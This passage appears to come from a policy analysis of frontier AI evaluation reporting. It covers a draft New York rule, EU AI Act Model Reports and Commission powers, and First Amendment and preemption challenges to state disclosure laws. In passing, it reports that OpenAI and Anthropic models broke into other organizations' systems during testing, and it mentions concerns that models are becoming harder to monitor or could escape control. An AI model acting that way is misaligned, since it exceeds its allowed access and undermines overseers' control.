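> 3. The developer shall leave no field blank. It may enter "not done" only for the human score and the result that would have changed the deployment decision. It shall mark any redacted field as withheld and give the reason.
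> 4. The developer may publish the table as part of a system card. It shall send the office a machine-readable copy on the same day and keep the test logs for five years.
> 5. The developer's frontier AI framework shall describe how it will comply with this rule.

Paragraph 4 allows for a system card because a rule requiring a separate report could conflict with RAISE. The office also can't remove developers' right to redact, which both New York's and California's laws grant. It could ask to see the redacted answers, but developers would worry about leaks. RAISE exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's freedom of information law but has no similar exemption for evaluation tables. For those, developers would have to rely on the freedom of information law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

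### What the office would have to show

RAISE requires the office to determine that an additional requirement will promote safety and transparency. The omissions that Reed and colleagues found in three 2025 system cards are good evidence for this. The office could also repeat their comparison on 2026 system cards to get more recent evidence and test its draft table.

New York's State Administrative Procedure Act would also require the office to publish the proposal, accept comments for at least 60 days, and explain the rule's legal basis, benefits, costs and alternatives. The costs should be low, since the draft accepts "not done" as an answer for human comparisons, the only expensive item. Even if the office started in January, it would probably not have a final rule before the second half of 2027.

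A developer could then sue, claiming that the office had made policy reserved for the legislature. New York's highest court struck down a state agency's restrictions on indoor smoking on this ground in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). It considered, among other things, whether the agency had balanced competing social goals on its own, whether it had made rules without guidance from the legislature, and whether it had acted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree. In 2022, the same court upheld a DFS rule requiring insurance agents and brokers to act in customers' best interest when recommending life insurance and annuities.

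The five items seem closer to the insurance rule than to the smoking restrictions. The legislature has already decided that developers must assess catastrophic risk and publish the results, so the office would be filling in details. A rule that required particular tests, banned a release above a certain score or added compulsory audits would be much harder to defend. If lawmakers debate the audits in RAISE Act 2.0 and don't pass them, a court may be less willing to let the office impose them.

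### How developers would respond

A developer operating in all three states would probably add the table to its ordinary system card, so readers everywhere would see it even if no other state required it. The card is already public and the same for all readers, so leaving the table out elsewhere would be pointless. Making a special version of the model for New York would cost far more than filling in a table, and withdrawing from New York would mean giving up a very large market.

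Developers would also try to limit what the rule made them reveal. They would comment on the draft, ask for broader exceptions and perhaps challenge the rule in court. Some might mark many fields as withheld or write "not done" beside every human score. More worryingly, they might run fewer formal tests under the framework, or label some tests as research, to have fewer rows to fill in. The office could discourage this by asking for a list of all dangerous-capability tests, but it would need a stronger legal argument because RAISE requires summaries only of assessments under the framework.

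Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring both say the three state laws have together created a de facto national standard. This is convincing for the duties the laws share, such as publishing a framework. The laws set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Similarly, a company that reports every item on one state's list also satisfies another state's, as long as the first list contains everything in the second.

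States also copy each other's laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modeled much of its law on the two earlier ones. If New York published a workable table in 2027, legislators elsewhere could adopt it with little effort. California might instead write its own standards, following the recommendations of November 2026, and choose different units. New York's office can already accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports. It could include a similar clause to accept other evaluation tables that contain the same items in the same units.

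A New York template therefore has a good chance of becoming the national one if the office adopts it, but adoption is far from certain. The office is new, its first tasks are registration and incident reports, and nothing public shows that it plans to specify the contents of evaluation reports. The White House also opposes letting one state set the terms for everyone. An official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy", and a federal law or a court could stop New York's rule before any other state copies it.

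## The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice: detailed reports to a regulator

In the European Union, a regulator already receives much of what a New York rule might require. Most leading developers have promised to send a Model Report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its tests and drew out the model's abilities. But it is confidential, and the public gets a summary at most.

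### The Act and the Code

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

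Two articles and an annex deal with evaluations:

- **Article 53** requires providers (the companies that put models on the market) to document how they tested a model and what the results were. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request.
- **Annex XI** lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations".
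- **Article 55** requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and reduce the risks.

Annex XI is more exact than California's four summaries because it names metrics as something a provider has to report. But a provider could write "accuracy" under metrics without giving the number of attempts. The annex doesn't mention the number of questions, the uncertainty range or human scores.

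The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission promised those that sign and follow it a reduced burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

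Signing the Code gives a company limited protection. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, describes the codes in recital 41 as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the Act. Breaking a promise in the Code is also not an offense in itself, so the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the Act. The broken promise would be good evidence of that failure if the company could not show how else it had complied.

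### What a Model Report must contain

Commitment 7 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the rules for the Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the versions of the model it offers or uses, including "differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks". The developer must also describe how it has used the model and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before a user types anything.

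Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

Measure 7.3 is the most important for evaluations. It requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with descriptions of:

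- "how the evaluations were conducted";
- "the tests and tasks involved";
- "how the model evaluations were scored";
- "how the model was elicited";
- how the scores compare with "human baselines (where applicable)", and across model versions and test settings.

The word "all" covers tests that a developer might prefer to leave out. Leaving one out would break a commitment, although the developer still judges which results are relevant.

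The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can use these samples to see what the prompts and tools looked like, but five are too few to check a score. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, the chance that five random attempts all fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The Office would need around 100 samples to estimate the success rate to within 8 percentage points. It can get them, because signatories must provide a "sufficiently large number" of samples on request.

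Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and to explain its choice of evaluator. If it used none, it must justify that.

Measure 7.6 deals well with models and reports that change after release. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer to a model already on the market, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and a log explaining the changes. A rule like this would clearly have covered OpenAI's corrections to the Astra system card.

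### What the appendix requires of the tests

The US state laws mostly leave testing methods to the developer. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter sets standards for the tests, starting with "high scientific and technical rigour". This means results must be accurate within the test setting, informative about behavior outside it, and reproducible.

Developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating a model. Examples include changing how much computing the model can use, giving it tools, rewriting prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario and reproduce the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model. A developer that tested a model only with web search switched off, and then sold it with web search, would struggle to meet the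 second requirement.

The testing teams must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which may be a helpful-only model. They must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is suitable for most risks and methods. They must have enough budget to look for software bugs and refusals that might have lowered the score.

Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators to test the model. They are excused if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A strict reading of "financial dependence" could exclude a small firm that gets most of its income from one AI company, but the Code doesn't set a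 limit.

### The five sample items

| Sample item | Closest requirement in the Code | What the AI Office might still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | Descriptions of versions; comparison of risks with safeguards on and with the model fully elicited | Which exact version produced each score |
| 2. Attempts and scoring rule | How the developer scored the evaluation | The average single-attempt score; the treatment of refusals |
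| 3. Tools, prompts and other help | How the developer elicited the model; five random samples | The full prompts for every test |
| 4. Number of questions and uncertainty | The tests and tasks involved | Both facts |
| 5. Human score and decisive result | Comparison with human baselines; conditions under which the justification would fail | A specific result, fixed before testing, that would have changed the decision |

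Item 3 is covered best, because a description of elicitation that omitted the tools would be plainly incomplete. Item 2 is covered fairly well, because a developer that counted a question as solved if any of ten attempts was right could hardly explain its scoring without mentioning the ten attempts. If the two developers with scores of 20% and 89% both submitted Model Reports, the AI Office would therefore know that the scores weren't comparable, but it would have to ask the second developer for a single-attempt score to compare them.

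The Code covers item 4 least well, which is odd because the item takes almost no effort to report. The Code's glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical significance, but only as examples of how a developer may show that its results are accurate. The AI Office could still insist on them, because the appendix requires accuracy and a score without an uncertainty range is poor evidence of it.

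The Code comes closer than the state laws to requiring the second half of item 5. Developers must define "measurable" risk tiers based on capabilities in their safety frameworks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. However, a tier such as "can substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon" is not a test score, and the developer can decide after testing which scores would show that the model had reached it. The framework has to be ready two weeks before the model goes on the market, when most of the testing may already be finished.

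A developer could also give less detail by citing a recital under which reporting detail should be proportionate to the risk. Small and medium-sized companies can reduce the detail to reflect their capacity. The first exception is more worrying because the developer's own tests are the main evidence of the risk.

### Who sees the report

The developer must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the AI Office lacks the power to withhold it, which made reporting so reliable for new drugs. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report that justifies the release. This report doesn't have to include the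 test results, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarized version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A signatory could satisfy this measure with much the same thin paragraph that would satisfy California's law.

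The AI Office must also keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets, among other things. Anyone can request documents from EU institutions, but the Commission would probably invoke the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. Even if the AI Office had ten reports with complete information about the number of attempts, it might be unable to publish a table comparing the companies by name. It could more safely publish totals, such as how many of the ten reports gave an uncertainty range.

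As with the US testing agreements, confidentiality probably makes developers more forthcoming, but that is no reason to withhold harmless facts such as the number of questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the AI Office reads the reports carefully.

The Code's rules on monitoring models after release contain its best provision for public comparison. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. The only exemption is for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could run the same test on each and publish all the test conditions.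 But developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a company could make them narrow enough to exclude its toughest critics.

### What signatories and non-signatories owe

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

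xAI's partial signature makes little difference to reporting on dangerous capabilities because Model Reports belong to the chapter it signed. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and general documentation.

Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as any other company with a comparable model. It must test models with systemic risk, document the tests as Annex XI requires and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. But Meta did not sign the Code, so it has not committed to sending a Model Report, supplying five random samples or updating its account every six months. Under the Act, a company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonized standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain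 the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might get more requests for information.

Meta could therefore end up answering many of the same questions, one request at a time. It could also argue that the Act doesn't require a fact that the Code requires, which a signatory can't easily argue while claiming to follow the Code. Since the Code is voluntary, a signatory that found a new reporting item too demanding might leave and be in the same position as Meta.

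Companies also have more time for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, they have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It relied on technical discussions with the companies instead. In European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and plans to continue them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use formal powers when discussions are not enough:

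1. **Information requests.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Model evaluations.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A recital of the Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, allows it to have independent experts do the testing.
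3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to comply with its documentation duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, a company can pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much better suited than California's to dealing with missing items. The Commission can ask for a missing fact, order the company to complete its documentation, and fine it for refusing. According to Mondaq, an incomplete or misleading answer to a request can also lead to a fine. The Commission would not need to prove that the original omission had misled anyone.

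The Commission's power to evaluate models is also stronger than anything in the US testing agreements, because a developer that refuses access risks a fine. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It could then run the same tests on every model, as CAISI can, but it isn't required to publish the scores.

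Staffing will limit how often it can do this. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more for enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The drafters had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. If that is right, the current staff could read every Model Report closely, but repeating many of the tests would be much harder.

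### The first information requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information under Article 91 in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates the requests to August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq gives August 29. The later date must be wrong, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by August 26 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which appeared on the weekend of August 29. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the exact day, and August 24 is the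 best available date.

The Commission said on September 1 that more than 30 companies had received requests (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Mondaq describes one set of requests covering safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received requests about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

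Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler considers them less simple than the title suggests. Companies whose models have systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which covers evaluations. The questions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether companies were asked for the number of attempts or the human score.

Virkkunen also revealed that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. The AI Office is therefore already using guidance outside the Code to tell developers in some detail what it expects. Guidance on what a report should contain would be a natural next step.

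In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, including their evaluation results. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, corrective order or fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

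### Adding an item for every company

The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, removed one way of adding a reporting item for every company but left several others.

| Method | Whom it would bind | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act amending Annex XI | Every company whose model has systemic risk | Appears unchanged |
| Implementing act approving the Code for the whole EU | Unclear | Removed |
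| Implementing act setting common rules | Every company the rules cover | Appears to remain, but only if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate |
| Harmonized standard | Nobody directly, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply | Still possible |
| Revised Code | Companies that sign the new version | Still possible |
| AI Office template | Nobody, unless the Act makes it compulsory | No basis in the Act for an evaluation template |

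A delegated act is a rule by which the Commission changes minor parts of a law under powers in that law. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments". The Omnibus removed some of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, but recital 41 doesn't mention the power in Article 53(6). The Commission would consult national experts. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would have three months to object, extendable by another three. An amendment could then bind Meta and OpenAI equally.

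The Commission could make a good case that technological developments justify the new items, though a company might argue that the number of attempts has nothing to do with such developments. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, and their scores depend on attempts, computing limits and software in ways that mattered much less when the EU drafted the annex. The new items would also only add detail to the "evaluation results" that the annex already requires.

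Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on methods of measurement and calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The provision applies "in particular" to computing and energy use, which suggests that those were the main concern, but the wording does not exclude other parts of Annex XI. The Commission could use it to require every company to report an average single-attempt score. The legal basis for this would be weaker than for adding a plain factual item to the annex, and a company could challenge the act in the EU courts.

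An amendment to Annex XI could reuse the fields in the draft New York rule and apply them to every evaluation a company uses to assess a systemic risk.

Implementing acts, by which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying a law, are less promising. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could use one to approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU. It never did, so it is unclear whether approval would have bound companies that had not signed the code. The Act also lets the Commission set common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Recital 41 does not list this power among those removed, but the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025 and has little reason to reverse that judgment to add five items. Under Article 41, the Commission can also adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard it has requested.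 Companies must then follow those specifications or justify using an equivalent alternative.

A harmonized standard would have more legal weight than the Code. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Meta could still choose another method, but it would have to show that the method was adequate. The main problem is that standards take a long time to write. Late standards were one reason the Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by more than a year. AI companies are also likely to have a strong influence on a standard for evaluations.

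Revising the Code would be quicker. The experts who led the drafting suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Code's transparency chapter already has a Model Documentation Form with separate fields and a note of who receives each one, so a similar form for evaluations would fit easily. A revision could also strengthen Measure 10.2 to require companies to publish the five items. A delegated act on Annex XI could not do this, because the annex covers only documentation for the authorities. But the companies would have to agree to the revision, and they would probably resist publication more than any other change.

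A template works well when the Act calls for one. Article 53 requires companies to publish a summary of their training data using the AI Office's template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* treats it as compulsory. Evaluations lack this kind of itemized public disclosure. According to Uuk, the Commission is also consulting on a template that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete when they assess effects on fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require a template for evaluation results, and the Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems with guidance and a voluntary template. The Parliament and the Council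 would have to amend the Act to make an evaluation template both compulsory and public.

The AI Office could get the five items without any of these changes by sending the same Article 91 request to each of the roughly ten companies it questioned about safety. The request would be binding on signatories and non-signatories alike, and could list the items as separate fields. The AI Office needs the number of attempts and the uncertainty range to judge whether an evaluation meets the state of the art, so it should be able to justify the questions easily. However, a request covers only the models it names, so the AI Office would have to repeat it for each new release.

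The AI Office could make the answers more routine by issuing guidance on the Code at the same time. A recital of the safety and security chapter requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could explain that a description of "how the model evaluations were scored" must include the number of attempts and the single-attempt score. This guidance would not bind Meta, which has not signed the Code, and a signatory could dispute an interpretation that went well beyond the text. But it could be in place within months, while the Commission prepared a delegated act that would also cover non-signatories.

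## Constitutional challenges and federal override of state reporting laws

Even a well-drafted, lawfully adopted state reporting rule can be struck down or overridden. A developer can argue in court that the rule violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Congress can also override state law (preemption), and the leading House bill on frontier AI would override state rules on evaluation reports in particular.

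### How courts test compelled disclosure

The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require such ads to mention the costs. Courts now apply the *Zauderer* test when a law requires companies to make factual, uncontroversial statements about their own products or services. Other compelled speech faces a stricter test.

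| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary |
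| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |

Disclosure laws usually survive the first test and rarely survive the last, so a case can turn on which test the court chooses.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. Each company had to say whether and how it defined six categories of content, including hate speech and misinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued over the law.

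The trial court refused to block the law in December 2023. Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues* explains that the judge applied *Zauderer* because companies only had to describe policies they already had. The judge reasoned that a report on a controversial subject was not necessarily controversial itself.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the category reports were not commercial speech. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the judges' objection that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices" and reveal its opinion on contentious issues, such as what counts as hate speech. The judges applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement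 failed it.

MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk, Says California Can't Force X To Disclose Content* reports that the judges did suggest narrower disclosures that might be acceptable. One was whether a company moderated certain categories, without defining them. Another was a sample of removed posts, without the reasons for removing them. Both would show what the company did without requiring its opinions.

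### *xAI v. Bonta*

The closest case to an AI reporting rule concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address "twelve enumerated topics", according to the court's order, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), so it is more itemized than the risk part of an SB 53 transparency report.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its three claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. The property in question is trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026.

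Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that the judge in this ruling decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge did not find the law constitutional, and the case continues. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues on the other side that transparency laws can break large technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year. Anyone planning to rely on the March order should check for a newer one.

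The court's reasoning on appeal will matter more for evaluation reports than which side wins. If the court upheld AB 2013 under *Zauderer*, rules requiring reports to state the number of attempts or questions would be in a strong position, because those facts are less sensitive than training data. If it struck the law down to protect trade secrets, most of the five sample items could still survive. A holding that technical documentation is not commercial speech would be much worse for all five.

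No court appears to have ruled on the constitutionality of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, though this is hard to confirm. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an account of the past year's preemption fights, mentions no such ruling. As of November 29, according to the article, it was still unclear whether the federal government's legal campaign would produce one before Congress passed a statute. The article focuses on federal action, so it may have missed a private lawsuit. RAISE doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, which makes an early ruling on it less likely.

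### Attempts per question or catastrophic risk?

One state rule might require developers to state the number of attempts per question, and another might require them to assess their catastrophic risk and publish the result. For a court to apply the lenient test to either rule, the state would have to show that the required statement was commercial, factual and uncontroversial.

Both rules are easiest to challenge on whether the speech is commercial. A system card doesn't offer anything for sale, and few companies would advertise a high score on a bioweapons test. The state would reply that the card describes a product, appears with it and influences customers. This argument is strongest when a developer uses the score in its marketing. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench without mentioning that the model had five attempts at each flaw. The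 Ohio lawyer's advertisement similarly made an attractive claim and left out a fact that changed its meaning.

The number of attempts is clearly factual, because anyone with the test logs can count them, but a risk assessment depends on guesses about who will attack, what help they already have and how well the safeguards will work. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it only requires developers to summarize assessments made under their own frameworks. But AB 587 failed in court even though it also required companies to report on their existing policies.

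The number of attempts is also less controversial than catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. In 2019 the same court allowed Berkeley to make shops tell customers about federal limits on radiation from cellphones. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as about glyphosate, but nobody disputes what "ten attempts" means. A developer could still argue that any table of bioweapons tests implies that its model is dangerous. The state can weaken this objection by requiring the same table whether the scores are high or low, and by letting developers add their own interpretation.

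Reporting the number of attempts is a tiny burden because the developer already has the logs, while a new risk assessment could take weeks of expert work. The requirement is also easy to link to the state's interest, because without the number of attempts, readers can mistake results of 89% and 20% for a real difference between equally capable models.

Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, an exactly specified reporting item would be easier to defend than a broad duty to assess risk. Like the sample of removed posts, it would give the public useful information without requiring the company to state an opinion. This narrower option would also weaken the case for the broad duty, because a developer could argue that the state had a less intrusive way to inform people.

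Requiring the number of attempts is therefore clearly safer, though it might not survive a challenge while it is unsettled whether system cards are commercial speech. Most of the other sample items carry a similar risk. The exception is the item asking what result would have changed the release decision, which comes close to asking for the company's opinion on how much danger is acceptable. The draft New York rule reduces this risk by letting a developer enter "not done". The state could also word the item as a question about a decision the company had recorded before testing.

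Exact wording also helps against a vagueness claim like xAI's. A company can plausibly say it doesn't know what counts as an adequate "summary" of its risk assessments, but it can hardly say it doesn't know what to enter in a field for the number of questions.

Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. Judges there could treat the same item differently.

### Does filing with a regulator help?

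*X Corp. v. Bonta* suggests that a state can't avoid the free-speech problem just by having developers send their answers to an agency instead of publishing them, because the reports in that case went to the attorney general. However, those reports were not confidential, since AB 587 also required the attorney general to publish them.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which the Ninth Circuit decided a month earlier, is more relevant. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, and to give the reports to the attorney general on request. Although the law kept the reports from the public, the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harm. SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are open to a similar objection, but they concern risks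 such as a model escaping control, not the content that children see online.

Confidential filing is more useful against a trade-secret claim, because an agency could receive a test's full prompts without revealing them to competitors, and a court would probably see less harm to the developer. Governments also routinely collect facts from companies, for example through tax returns and safety inspections, and courts rarely treat this as a serious speech problem.

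For the sample items, the best approach is to publish the counts and scores and file the prompts confidentially, which there are also non-legal reasons to do. Filing everything confidentially would prevent public comparison and add only modest legal protection.

### What the executive branch can do alone

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a presidential order alone can't cancel a state statute. Butler (2025) makes this point in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for state authority.

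President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws. The order doesn't require developers to report anything about their evaluations.

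Its most relevant part for reporting items calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that this proceeding and the Commerce Department's review had both stalled. Even if the FCC finished a standard, a court might rule that Congress never gave the agency power over AI models.

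The task force, created in January 2026, needs a legal basis for each lawsuit. It can't easily argue that SB 53 conflicts with federal law on frontier AI reports, because Congress has not passed one. It could argue that the state burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The task force's best argument probably rests on the First Amendment, but exact reporting items would weaken it.

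On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that, according to Broadband Breakfast, treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if adopted, the policy statement wouldn't bind the courts.

Federal pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a court victory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any judge ruled. In Utah, the White House called a frontier AI transparency bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A legislature considering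 a stricter version of SB 53 could face the same pressure.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Only Congress can override all the state reporting laws at once, and its members have proposed several ways to do so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft would turn the main state frontier laws into national standards. The draft would also have overridden AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court.

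The reporting duty in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) closely resembles California's. With each new frontier model, a developer would have to publish "information relating to" each catastrophic risk assessment, its results and the extent of outside involvement. A paragraph that reports a 60% virology score with little detail might satisfy this.

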